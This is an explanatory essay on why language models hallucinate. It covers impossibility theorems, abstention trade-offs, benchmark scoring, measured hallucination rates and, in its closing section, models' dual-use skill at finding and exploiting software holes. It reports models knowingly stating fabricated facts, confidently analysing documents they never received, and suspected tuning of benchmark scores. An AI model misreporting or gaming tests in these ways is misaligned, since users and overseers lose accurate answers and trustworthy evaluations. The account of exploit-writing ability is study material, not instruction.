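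They define a formal world in which every prompt has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if, however long its training lasts, there is always at least one prompt for which its output differs from the correct one. They then use diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Put all the models in a list, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and put all possible prompts in another list. Then define the correct answer to the first prompt as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second prompt as something other than the second model's answer, and so on:

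| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Every model in the list is now wrong at least once. A second theorem shows that each model can be made wrong on infinitely many prompts. The correct answer to the first prompt is chosen to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second prompt to differ from the first two models' answers, and so on, which is possible because answers can be any string of text. The tenth model is then wrong on the tenth prompt and every later one. A third theorem applies the same reasoning to any single model by treating it as a list with one entry.

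*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) extends the argument to models that assign probabilities to several outputs. Its example is a request for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot produce. Any sentence the model produces fails to meet the request, and so does a refusal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also extends the argument, calling hallucination "pervasive rather than exceptional" because the number of errors is infinite.

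The mathematics is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the 2024 paper's title suggests. The proof constructs its "correct" answers solely to contradict the models in the list, and they have no connection to facts about chemistry or people's birthdays. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because the formal world is part of it. The result does show that no model can be right in every conceivable world, but it doesn't show how often a model is wrong in ours. Their definition also allows only one correct output per prompt, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. This rules out abstaining, which Kalai and colleagues rely on as a way for models to avoid hallucinating.

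Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but dispute its importance. They prove a stronger version, in which there is a single set of correct answers that every possible model gets wrong on infinitely many prompts. But an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users send the first prompt on a list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails on infinitely many prompts, but on average it would fail less than once in every million prompts users send.

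Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, with enough correct training examples, a developer can push the probability of hallucination as close to zero as desired. Their proof uses a deliberately crude program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to any other question. This works because long questions are rare and, with enough data, almost every short question will have appeared. They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than the limits of computation.

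However, the amount of data required can be absurdly large. Even if questions used only 26 letters and a space and almost never exceeded 20 characters, Suzuki and colleagues' formula would require more than 10^30 examples. They also show that no other method can do much better unless it assumes something about how language or the world works. They acknowledge all this and present the result only as a reply to the diagonal argument. It succeeds as a reply, but it gives developers no practical way to stop hallucinations.

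Suzuki and colleagues' result does not refute Kalai and Vempala's theorem, and the two are compatible. Kalai and Vempala assume that the training documents come from the same distribution as the text the model has to predict, although Suzuki and colleagues set the theorem aside as a result about training data that differ from the real world. The memorising program fails only on questions missing from its data, and the Good-Turing estimate measures the share of such questions. For a fixed distribution of questions, that share shrinks as the data grow. But there are always new facts about people's birthdays and what they ate for lunch, so the training text never includes all facts of this kind.

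## What it costs to make a model stop guessing

Developers can train an assistant to say "I don't know" about birthdays missing from its training text, which cannot include them all. The lower bound on errors does not prevent this, because it applies only to models that stay calibrated. But abstaining also eliminates the guesses that would have been right.

Suppose someone asks a model 1,000 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 400 of them, a 60% chance on 300, and a 10% chance on the other 300. If it answers everything, it gets about 590 right and 410 wrong. If it declines the 300 hardest questions, it loses about 30 correct answers and avoids about 270 errors, or 0.11 correct answers lost per error avoided. If it also declines the middle group, it loses about 180 more correct answers and avoids about 120 more errors, or 1.5 lost per error avoided.

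When a model declines questions on which its chance of being right is p, it loses, on average, p/(1 − p) correct answers for each error it avoids. This ratio is therefore low for the first abstentions and rises as the model starts to decline questions it is more likely to get right.

How many correct answers a model loses by abstaining also depends on how well it can tell the three groups apart. A model could assign 59% confidence to all 1,000 answers and be calibrated, like the forecaster who gives the yearly average every day. But it would have no way to choose which questions to decline, so it would lose about 1.4 correct answers for each error it avoided. A model that could tell which of its answers were right would lose no correct answers by abstaining on the rest.

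### Why tests reward guessing

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Kalai and colleagues show that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of rule, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

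"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair despite containing hallucinations. Several of the other benchmarks also use language-model graders, which sometimes accept confident wrong answers.

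Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while the main benchmarks stay as they are. They contrast hallucination with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies. A developer can fix this separable flaw with a single test, because dropping the word hardly affects the model's other scores. Guessing is harder to remove because a model that stops guessing scores lower on most other tests, even if its users are better off.

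Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The paper gives it as 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% guess can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points for answering, so it should abstain. With a target of 0.5, the penalty is only 1 and the same guess is worth +0.2, so the model should answer.

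The penalty also sets how many correct answers the model should give up to avoid one error. With a penalty of 3, it should give up as many as three. Someone playing a quiz might want a much lower penalty than someone checking a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues would ideally match the penalty to the harm an error would do, but they consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, the application and the user.

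Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams do it, and the American SAT once did. The proposal's main novelty is to state the confidence target openly in the benchmarks that developers already care about. When the target is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others. Stating it allows one model to be best at every target by adjusting its answers. The model can also give a vaguer answer instead of none. If it isn't sure of a date, it may still be 75% sure that the birthday is "sometime in autumn", which is of some use to the person who asked.

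The argument shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from those rewards. Some evidence fits the explanation. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested leading models on school mathematics, medical questions and hard science questions, and found that the models almost never abstained, even when the prompt warned of severe penalties for errors. They suggest that a prompt cannot override training that rewards any answer over no answer. If so, adding a confidence target to a benchmark will do little until developers train their models to score well under the new rule.

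### An abstaining model and a guessing one

OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark asks short factual questions and sorts the responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions. In their summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues use it to compare two of the company's models:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

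The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini. But if a wrong answer subtracts one point, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The newer model gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only 2 fewer correct ones, so it lost about 0.04 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided.

That rate is probably too favourable to abstention, because the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess. Measuring the effect of abstaining alone would require making GPT-5-thinking-mini answer the 52% of questions it declined. If it got a tenth of those right, abstaining lowered its accuracy by about 5 points rather than 2, which would still be a small loss for avoiding 47 errors per 100 questions.

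The newer model is still unreliable at choosing when to answer. It was right on 46% of the questions it attempted. If a right answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, the model would score lower than a program that always replied "I don't know" and scored zero.

Greater ability alone doesn't seem to make a model abstain. OpenAI reported in *Introducing SimpleQA* that o1-mini and o1-preview, which it designed to spend more time thinking, declined questions more often than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. It suggested that reasoning might help a model recognise what it doesn't know. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, declined only 1% of the questions.

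### Signals of uncertainty inside the model

A model can easily abstain from guessing only if something in it distinguishes its guesses from its better-founded answers. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kadavath and others as evidence that models have such a signal. A model's stated confidence and its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it runs) both help predict whether its answers are right. Kalai and colleagues also argue that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. A small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to work out how far to trust its answer.

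Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a recurring pattern of "fabrication awareness", in which the model invented facts while descriptions of its activations identified them as fabricated. The descriptions came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's activations into short English text. Another system based on Claude searched records of the model's work for places where these descriptions conflicted with its stated reasoning or contained more than it had written. Anthropic also found what it called a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

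If these descriptions are accurate, hallucination is partly a matter of propensity, because Opus 5 had information that it was making a statement up and made it anyway. A developer could perhaps reduce this kind of hallucination without removing anything the model has learned.

Anthropic does not report how often the pattern occurred, though. It looked mostly at an early version of Opus 5, and at records that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so the sample isn't representative of ordinary use.

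The tool may also mislead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced it only in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its training begins with another model's guesses about what the network might be thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes tests on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in which the researchers deliberately made those guesses implausible. The resulting tool's descriptions were implausible 99.3% of the time, yet they reproduced the original activations almost as accurately as plausible ones did. A description can therefore pass the main technical check, which is reconstruction, and still be wrong. The tool did resist some milder interference, such as irrelevant statements in the guesses. Fabrication awareness is best treated as a promising lead that agrees with older evidence from other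 methods.

Even a perfect measure of a model's uncertainty would miss some errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers do not always come from guessing. Models also repeat common human misconceptions, and when they do so with high confidence, they have no reason to abstain. Some answers marked wrong are valid but missing from the test's answer key.

### Training a model to abstain

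Mohamadi and his co-authors also tried to reduce guessing through training. They started with a common form of reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and rewards only correct ones, then added a penalty for errors. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, used as a training signal. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), so λ = 3 again corresponds to a target of 75%.

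Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off curve on difficult mathematics problems and on medical questions. In medicine, the curve also held on a set of questions the model had not trained on, which suggests the model had learned something more general than which questions to skip.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that rewards the model directly for saying "I don't know". This should have much the same effect as penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns nothing, a reward of 0.75 for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers. Across several models and datasets, changing this reward directly controlled the balance between accuracy and fewer hallucinations.

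Both experiments support the view that guessing is partly a tendency that training can change. But they describe a trade-off that the developer can adjust, which is a weaker result than removing hallucinations without losing correct answers. The model should be expected to withhold more correct answers as the reward favours abstention more strongly. How many it withholds at a given threshold depends on how well it separates its correct answers from its wrong ones.

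Penalizing wrong answers during training may also keep a model from learning some skills, and a test of the finished model would not reveal this. Suppose a model early in training solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, each attempt averages −1.4 points, so the model scores better by abstaining. If it stops trying, it may never learn to solve problems that it could have mastered with practice. A developer could avoid this by teaching the skill first and introducing the penalty later.

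Some withheld answers may be recoverable. Mohamadi and his co-authors describe two ways to use an abstention as a signal that a question needs more work. One passes the question through several models with different tolerances for risk, and the other asks the same model again. Both use more computing time, but that may be better than losing an answer or making an error.

The alternative to abstention is to teach the model the missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gekhman and others in which simple fine-tuning on new information reduced hallucinations at first and later increased them. More knowledge can also come with more guessing. On a test of recall without web access, Claude Opus 5 gave more correct answers and more false ones than its predecessor, so it must have abstained less.

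### Validity and breadth

Another line of theory suggests that a model can guarantee truthfulness only by limiting the range of what it says. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine an infinite set of valid strings, called the true language. An algorithm is given a possibly infinite list of candidate languages that includes the true one but doesn't identify it. An adversary then gives the algorithm valid strings one at a time, in any order. From some point on, the algorithm must produce only valid strings that it has not yet been given. It never receives an invalid string or any feedback on its outputs.

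Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always succeed at this, even though it usually cannot identify the true language among the candidates. However, their algorithm does so by restricting its output to narrower and narrower sets of strings. They asked whether this loss of breadth was necessary.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that, for most lists of candidate languages, no model in a large class can achieve both consistency (being able to output only unseen valid strings) and breadth (being able to output every unseen valid string). The class includes models that predict text piece by piece, as chatbots do. The training strings are random samples from the true language, and achieving both properties means that the probability of each approaches 1 as the number of samples grows. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) independently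 reached similar negative results in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

Suppose, for example, that the strings are whole numbers and that the true language contains either all of them or all but one. Every valid number will eventually appear in the examples, but at any moment some numbers haven't appeared yet, and the algorithm can't tell whether one of them is forbidden. If it outputs all of them, it may include an error. It can eventually avoid errors by outputting only numbers larger than the count of examples so far, since that count will at some point exceed any forbidden number, but it may then leave out some small valid numbers.

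A user would notice a lack of breadth if the model kept recommending the same few books or discussed only famous people. Kalavasis and colleagues give an extreme example, a model that never hallucinates because its only output is "I am a language model". But their definition of breadth is far stricter than any user's would be. In the example with whole numbers, the cautious algorithm fails to meet it because it omits a handful of numbers out of infinitely many. The basic setting also has no prompts, so we can't infer from the theorem how many of a user's questions a truthful model would have to decline.

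Researchers have since tried less demanding definitions of breadth. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found that the conflict persisted under every formal definition in the earlier work. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) replaced the all-or-nothing test with density, roughly the share of the true language that an algorithm covers.

The answer depends on how one measures that share. According to *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), an algorithm can always combine validity with almost perfect breadth if one measures breadth by putting the valid strings in a fixed order and averaging from the start. But for some lists of candidates, every valid algorithm leaves arbitrarily large gaps somewhere in the language. A model might similarly have excellent coverage on average but produce little about some subjects.

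It is also unclear how much breadth a model would gain by making more errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that, for every combination of error rate and density, there is a list of candidates for which an algorithm can achieve that combination but nothing stricter. It leaves open when a higher error rate would let an algorithm cover more of the language.

The impossibility result of Kalavasis and colleagues also depends on the absence of negative examples. They prove that consistency and full breadth are compatible, for any list of candidates, when the training data includes strings marked as invalid. In the example with whole numbers, the algorithm can output every number until somebody marks one as wrong, and then drop that number. Post-training provides this kind of feedback, which they suggest can be crucial for reducing hallucinations without narrowing the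 model's output. It should help most where errors follow a pattern. Marking one invented birthday as wrong gives a model almost no information about the next person's birthday, so the most useful thing it can learn from the correction is to abstain.

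## How often reasoning models and retrieval tools still state falsehoods

In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model of that name, the most capable OpenAI had broadly released. An independent test put the same model's rate at about 51%. The two figures are compatible because the tests count different things. The lower figure appears to cover false claims the model makes about its own abilities. The higher one covers difficult factual questions the model had to answer from memory, excluding those it got right.

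### Why the rates are hard to compare

Tests of hallucination differ in what the model can consult. In a closed-book test, it has no documents or web access, so the result depends on what it retained from training and how readily it guesses. In a summary test, the model receives a text to summarise, and anything the text does not support counts as a hallucination. A summary can therefore pass while repeating an error in the source, or fail for adding a true fact from elsewhere. The software company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of this type. When a test allows web search, a wrong answer may come from the search engine or a website. CodingFleet (2026) lists summary rates and closed-book rates on one page, and notes that they measure different things.

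Tests also differ in whether they measure errors per claim or per response. Suppose each factual claim in a 30-claim response independently has a 1% chance of being false. The response then has a 26% chance of containing at least one falsehood, and a developer could truthfully advertise either number.

The denominator of a hallucination rate matters just as much. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. A language model wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers.

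In early September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% of the questions right and had a net score of 43, so it must have got about 24% of all questions wrong. Those errors were roughly 26% of the questions it tried to answer and 73% of the questions it did not get right. Only the 73% is a hallucination rate in the company's sense. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for a Google model, which means that the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining on 91% of the questions it did not get right. It does not mean that nine in ten of its answers were false.

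A low rate can also mislead. The lowest in September, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that probably can answer few of the questions correctly and declines nearly all the rest. The rate is best read as a measure of how prone a model is to answer wrongly instead of declining. The share of all questions answered wrongly is a better guide to how many falsehoods a user can expect, though it will be too high for someone who asks easier questions.

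### Reasoning models from o1 to autumn 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reported a rise in hallucinations on PersonQA, the company's own closed-book test of facts about people. The older o1 answered 47% of the questions correctly and hallucinated on 16%. The figures were 59% and 33% for o3, and 36% and 48% for the smaller o4-mini. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and so more true ones as well as more false ones.

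If both percentages are shares of all questions, o3 answered more questions than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

The series is hard to extend to current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its safety scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards, because the datasets and graders change. AA-Omniscience gives a better series. When it began in November 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

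The table gives results per 100 questions on the original version of the test. Wrong-answer counts are calculated from the published accuracy and either the hallucination rate or the net score.

| Model | Scores from | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
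| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 51 | 7 | 42 | 15% |

The GPT-5 and Grok 4 figures are from Jackson and colleagues, the GPT-5.5 figures are from Artificial Analysis, and the Astra and Argon figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon*. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* gives Astra's rate as 54%, not 51%, which would add only one wrong answer per 100.

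Fable 5.1 gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, although its hallucination rate was only slightly lower. This was mainly because it knew more, so there were fewer questions it could get wrong. Extra knowledge can do little to reduce errors when a model hardly ever abstains, as with GPT-5.5, which got 18 more questions right than Grok 4 but only 2 fewer wrong.

Anthropic's own results for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, show the same tension within one family of models. Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49 (49 on the scale used above) on the public part of AA-Omniscience. Its accuracy was 11% higher than that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate was also 6% higher. Unlike Artificial Analysis, Anthropic appears to count hallucinations as a share of all questions.

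If those differences are percentage points, Opus 5 answered 17 more questions out of every 100 than Opus 4.8, and about 65% of the additional answers were right. That is a much better result than o3 got from answering more questions. If a wrong answer loses one point, Opus 5 scores 5 points more per 100 questions than Opus 4.8. With a confidence target of 75%, at which a wrong answer loses three points, Opus 5 would score 7 points less than Opus 4.8.

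### How errors survive retrieval

A retrieval tool searches the web or a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds along with the user's question. This should help a lot with arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because the theorem about facts that appear only once in the training text sets no minimum error rate for facts the model can read in its input. Retrieval tools still make errors, which can arise at each step between the question and the answer.

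A retrieval tool first turns the question into a search and picks a few passages that seem to match. A passage can match the question's wording and still be out of date or about a different case with a similar name. The collection the tool searches may also lack the right document.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, collected examples that look like failures at this step when it put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results, several chatbots gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. An outside observer can't easily tell whether the model used an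 old web page or answered from its training data without searching properly.

Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misread it. Full Fact asked Google's Gemini how many migrants had arrived in the UK by small boat in the first half of 2026, and on 4 August it answered 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the people who arrived on 1 August.

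A model may also answer as if it had received a document when it hadn't, perhaps because an upload failed. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, cites a test in which OpenAI asked questions about images it had removed. OpenAI's o3 model still answered 86.7% of the time. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a rate of 9% on the same test. This behavior seems to have been much easier to reduce than guessing at obscure facts, perhaps because a model can easily detect a missing image.

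Finally, the model adds citations to its statements, and it may cite a real document that does not support the sentence next to it. Users can easily miss this because the link works and the document is about the right subject, whereas anyone who looks for an invented source will find that it doesn't exist.

A retrieval tool has to find the right document, read it correctly and cite it correctly, and small failure rates add up over these steps. If the tool succeeds at each step 95% of the time, about one in seven of its answers has a fault. A better model will misread fewer passages, and it may detect that a passage does not answer the question and search again. If the collection lacks the right document, though, even a better model has to abstain.

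### Tests of legal, news and medical tools

The first careful measurement of a retrieval tool came from legal research, where some vendors had advertised their products as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues, a group based at Stanford, wrote just over 200 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), registered their method in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement.

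Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%. GPT-4, which had no retrieval, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval helped, but much less than the advertising implied. One question asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in the case that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States. She had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the false premise and added false details.

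Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had similar hallucination rates, the lowest of the products tested, but they were not equally useful. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI answered only about a fifth accurately, because most of its responses were incomplete answers or refusals.

These numbers describe 2024 products, and vendors have had time to switch to newer models, but the numbers are still cited as current. In *LLM Hallucinations Proven Impossible to Fully Eliminate*, Voss (September 2026) wrote that legal tools "still" hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, but gave no newer measurement.

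Newer legal tests cover whole pieces of work instead of short answers. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) lists among the company's other tests, has 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. In the original version, one language model graded each document against a list of criteria. Version 1.1 uses a panel of three judges and also checks each document against its sources. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. A checklist alone can miss such errors, because a memo can cover every required point and still base one of them on something that is not in the file.

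Evidence from the courts is less direct. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports that the number of court cases involving AI-generated errors fell worldwide in the second and third quarters of 2026. The tools may have improved, or lawyers may have learned to check their citations after seeing colleagues fined.

In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of how AI assistants answer questions about current events. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The widely quoted 45% is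 not a hallucination rate, because it also includes problems such as poor sourcing.

Full Fact's test is the closest successor for 2026, though it had a different purpose. If every daily run was complete, it produced about 7,700 answers to only 22 questions, which makes it better at detecting inconsistency than at estimating an overall error rate. The chatbots generally answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation, but the same chatbot could answer a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next. For example, England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Asked for the year of the last win, several chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others, an inconsistency that a one-day test would have missed.

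Medical AI tools can also leave out important information. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study of a generative AI tool built into a hospital's electronic patient records. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of the patients' records. Counting false statements doesn't capture these omissions, because an answer can be accurate and still leave out a relevant allergy.

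### Whether the remaining errors fall as models improve

Some kinds of hallucination have nearly disappeared. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 50 behaviours that researchers had attributed to language models between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 to late 2026. The newer models almost never cited academic sources that do not exist. This result fits well with Kalai and Vempala's 2023 argument that the statistics of training do not force a model to invent references.

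The analysis appeared as a blog post without peer review, so it deserves some caution. Even if the newest models fabricate less, readers don't necessarily see fewer fabrications. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

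In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that larger models were more accurate on obscure facts but did not have lower hallucination rates.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview suggests that a developer can sometimes reduce guessing without losing correct answers. Its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, had a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's, which implies about 53 right answers and 40 wrong ones per 100 questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. Combined with its net score of 33, that implies about 54 right and 21 wrong. These are rough calculations from rounded figures, but errors seem to have nearly halved while accuracy stayed about the same. At least some of Gemini 3 Pro's guessing was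 therefore separable from its ability to answer correctly.

Models of equal general ability also differ widely in their hallucination rates. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and other skills, but Astra's hallucination rate was more than three times Argon's. Their net scores on AA-Omniscience were still almost identical, because Argon gave about 12 fewer wrong answers and 12 fewer right answers per 100 questions. The index and AA-Omniscience are not entirely independent, since AA-Omniscience was one of the index's tests in early September.

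That is about one correct answer lost for each error avoided, far worse than the 0.04 between o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini. Part of the gap may reflect what the two models know rather than how willing they are to guess. But one would expect a worse ratio once the easy gains have been made.

Google may also have trained Argon to do well on this sort of test. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that two people familiar with Google's internal evaluations suspected engineers of optimising benchmark scores at the expense of the product. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. This makes it unlikely that models in general have memorised the published answers, but a model could still have learned to abstain on questions that look like these while guessing elsewhere.

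In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, so scores on the new version, 1.1, are not comparable with those in the table. Argon's hallucination rate is 4% on the new version, compared with 15% on the old one, which shows how much the rate can depend on the choice of questions. Gemini 4 Carbon, another Google model, leads with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. That works out to about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 68 right and 22 wrong for Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon therefore gives about one fewer right answer for every two errors it avoids.

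Gemini 4 Carbon's caution does not seem to come with lower general ability. It scores ten points higher than Fable 5.1 on the latest version of the Intelligence Index, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). But Carbon leaves about 37 of every 100 questions unanswered or only partly answered, compared with about 10 for Fable 5.1.

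## Why dangerous skills grow with useful ones

A model that breaks into a computer on request has succeeded at the user's task, unlike one that invents a birthday. A developer therefore can't reduce this kind of harm by making the model more accurate, and has to give up some usefulness instead. How much depends largely on whether the dangerous ability comes from knowledge or skill.

Knowledge means particular facts, and skill means what a model can work out for itself. A burglar who understands alarms can get into houses he has never seen, while one who has only memorised a family's alarm code can get into that one house until the code changes. In software, a developer can keep a list of known security holes out of the training text, or erase it from the model later, and the model may then lose the holes it couldn't have found itself. But a model that can find unreported mistakes by reading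 a program doesn't need the list.

A security flaw in a program can usually be found by examining the source code, unlike an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday. Some dangerous facts are arbitrary in this way, such as a laboratory result that no one could predict without doing the experiment, and these should be easier to remove from a model.

Skill with software depends on knowledge of things like programming languages and operating systems. Programmers need this knowledge for ordinary work, so a model without it would be bad at coding.

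### Finding holes that nobody has reported

If a security test uses holes that are already public, a model can score well from memory. Carlini and colleagues therefore had Claude Mythos Preview look for unknown holes, which it cannot have read about in training. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system, told the model in a short prompt to find a security hole, and left it to work. Typically the model read the code, formed a suspicion, ran the program to check it, and repeated this until it had a bug report or concluded there was nothing to report. Another copy of the model then judged whether the reported bug was real and important. The model found a hole in the video software FFmpeg that human reviewers and automated tests had missed since 2010.

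Finding a security hole is much like tracking down the cause of an ordinary crash, and many security holes are bugs that an attacker can use. A model that gets better at debugging should therefore get better at finding them. Attackers and defenders do the same work until they find a hole. Then a defender writes a patch, while an attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the hole to do something the owner has not allowed.

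If a developer could remove a model's skill at exploiting security holes but keep its skill at finding them, the model would be less useful to defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation, notes that Mythos Preview raised few false alarms, and partly credits the model's skill at writing exploits. A working exploit proves that a hole is real. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that the model could combine several minor holes into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor holes to fix.

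This help matters because people can't check and fix holes as fast as the model finds them. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential holes the model had found. Human experts had checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Maintainers who can fix only some of the reported holes need such ratings to choose which ones. So even exploit writing is partly inseparable by use.

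### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's skill at cyberattacks to general improvements rather than explicit training. The skill increased suddenly. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, tried to turn security holes it had found in Firefox into working exploits and succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If general improvements alone produced this skill, any company that builds an equally good coding model will also get a model skilled at cyberattacks, whether or not it wants one.

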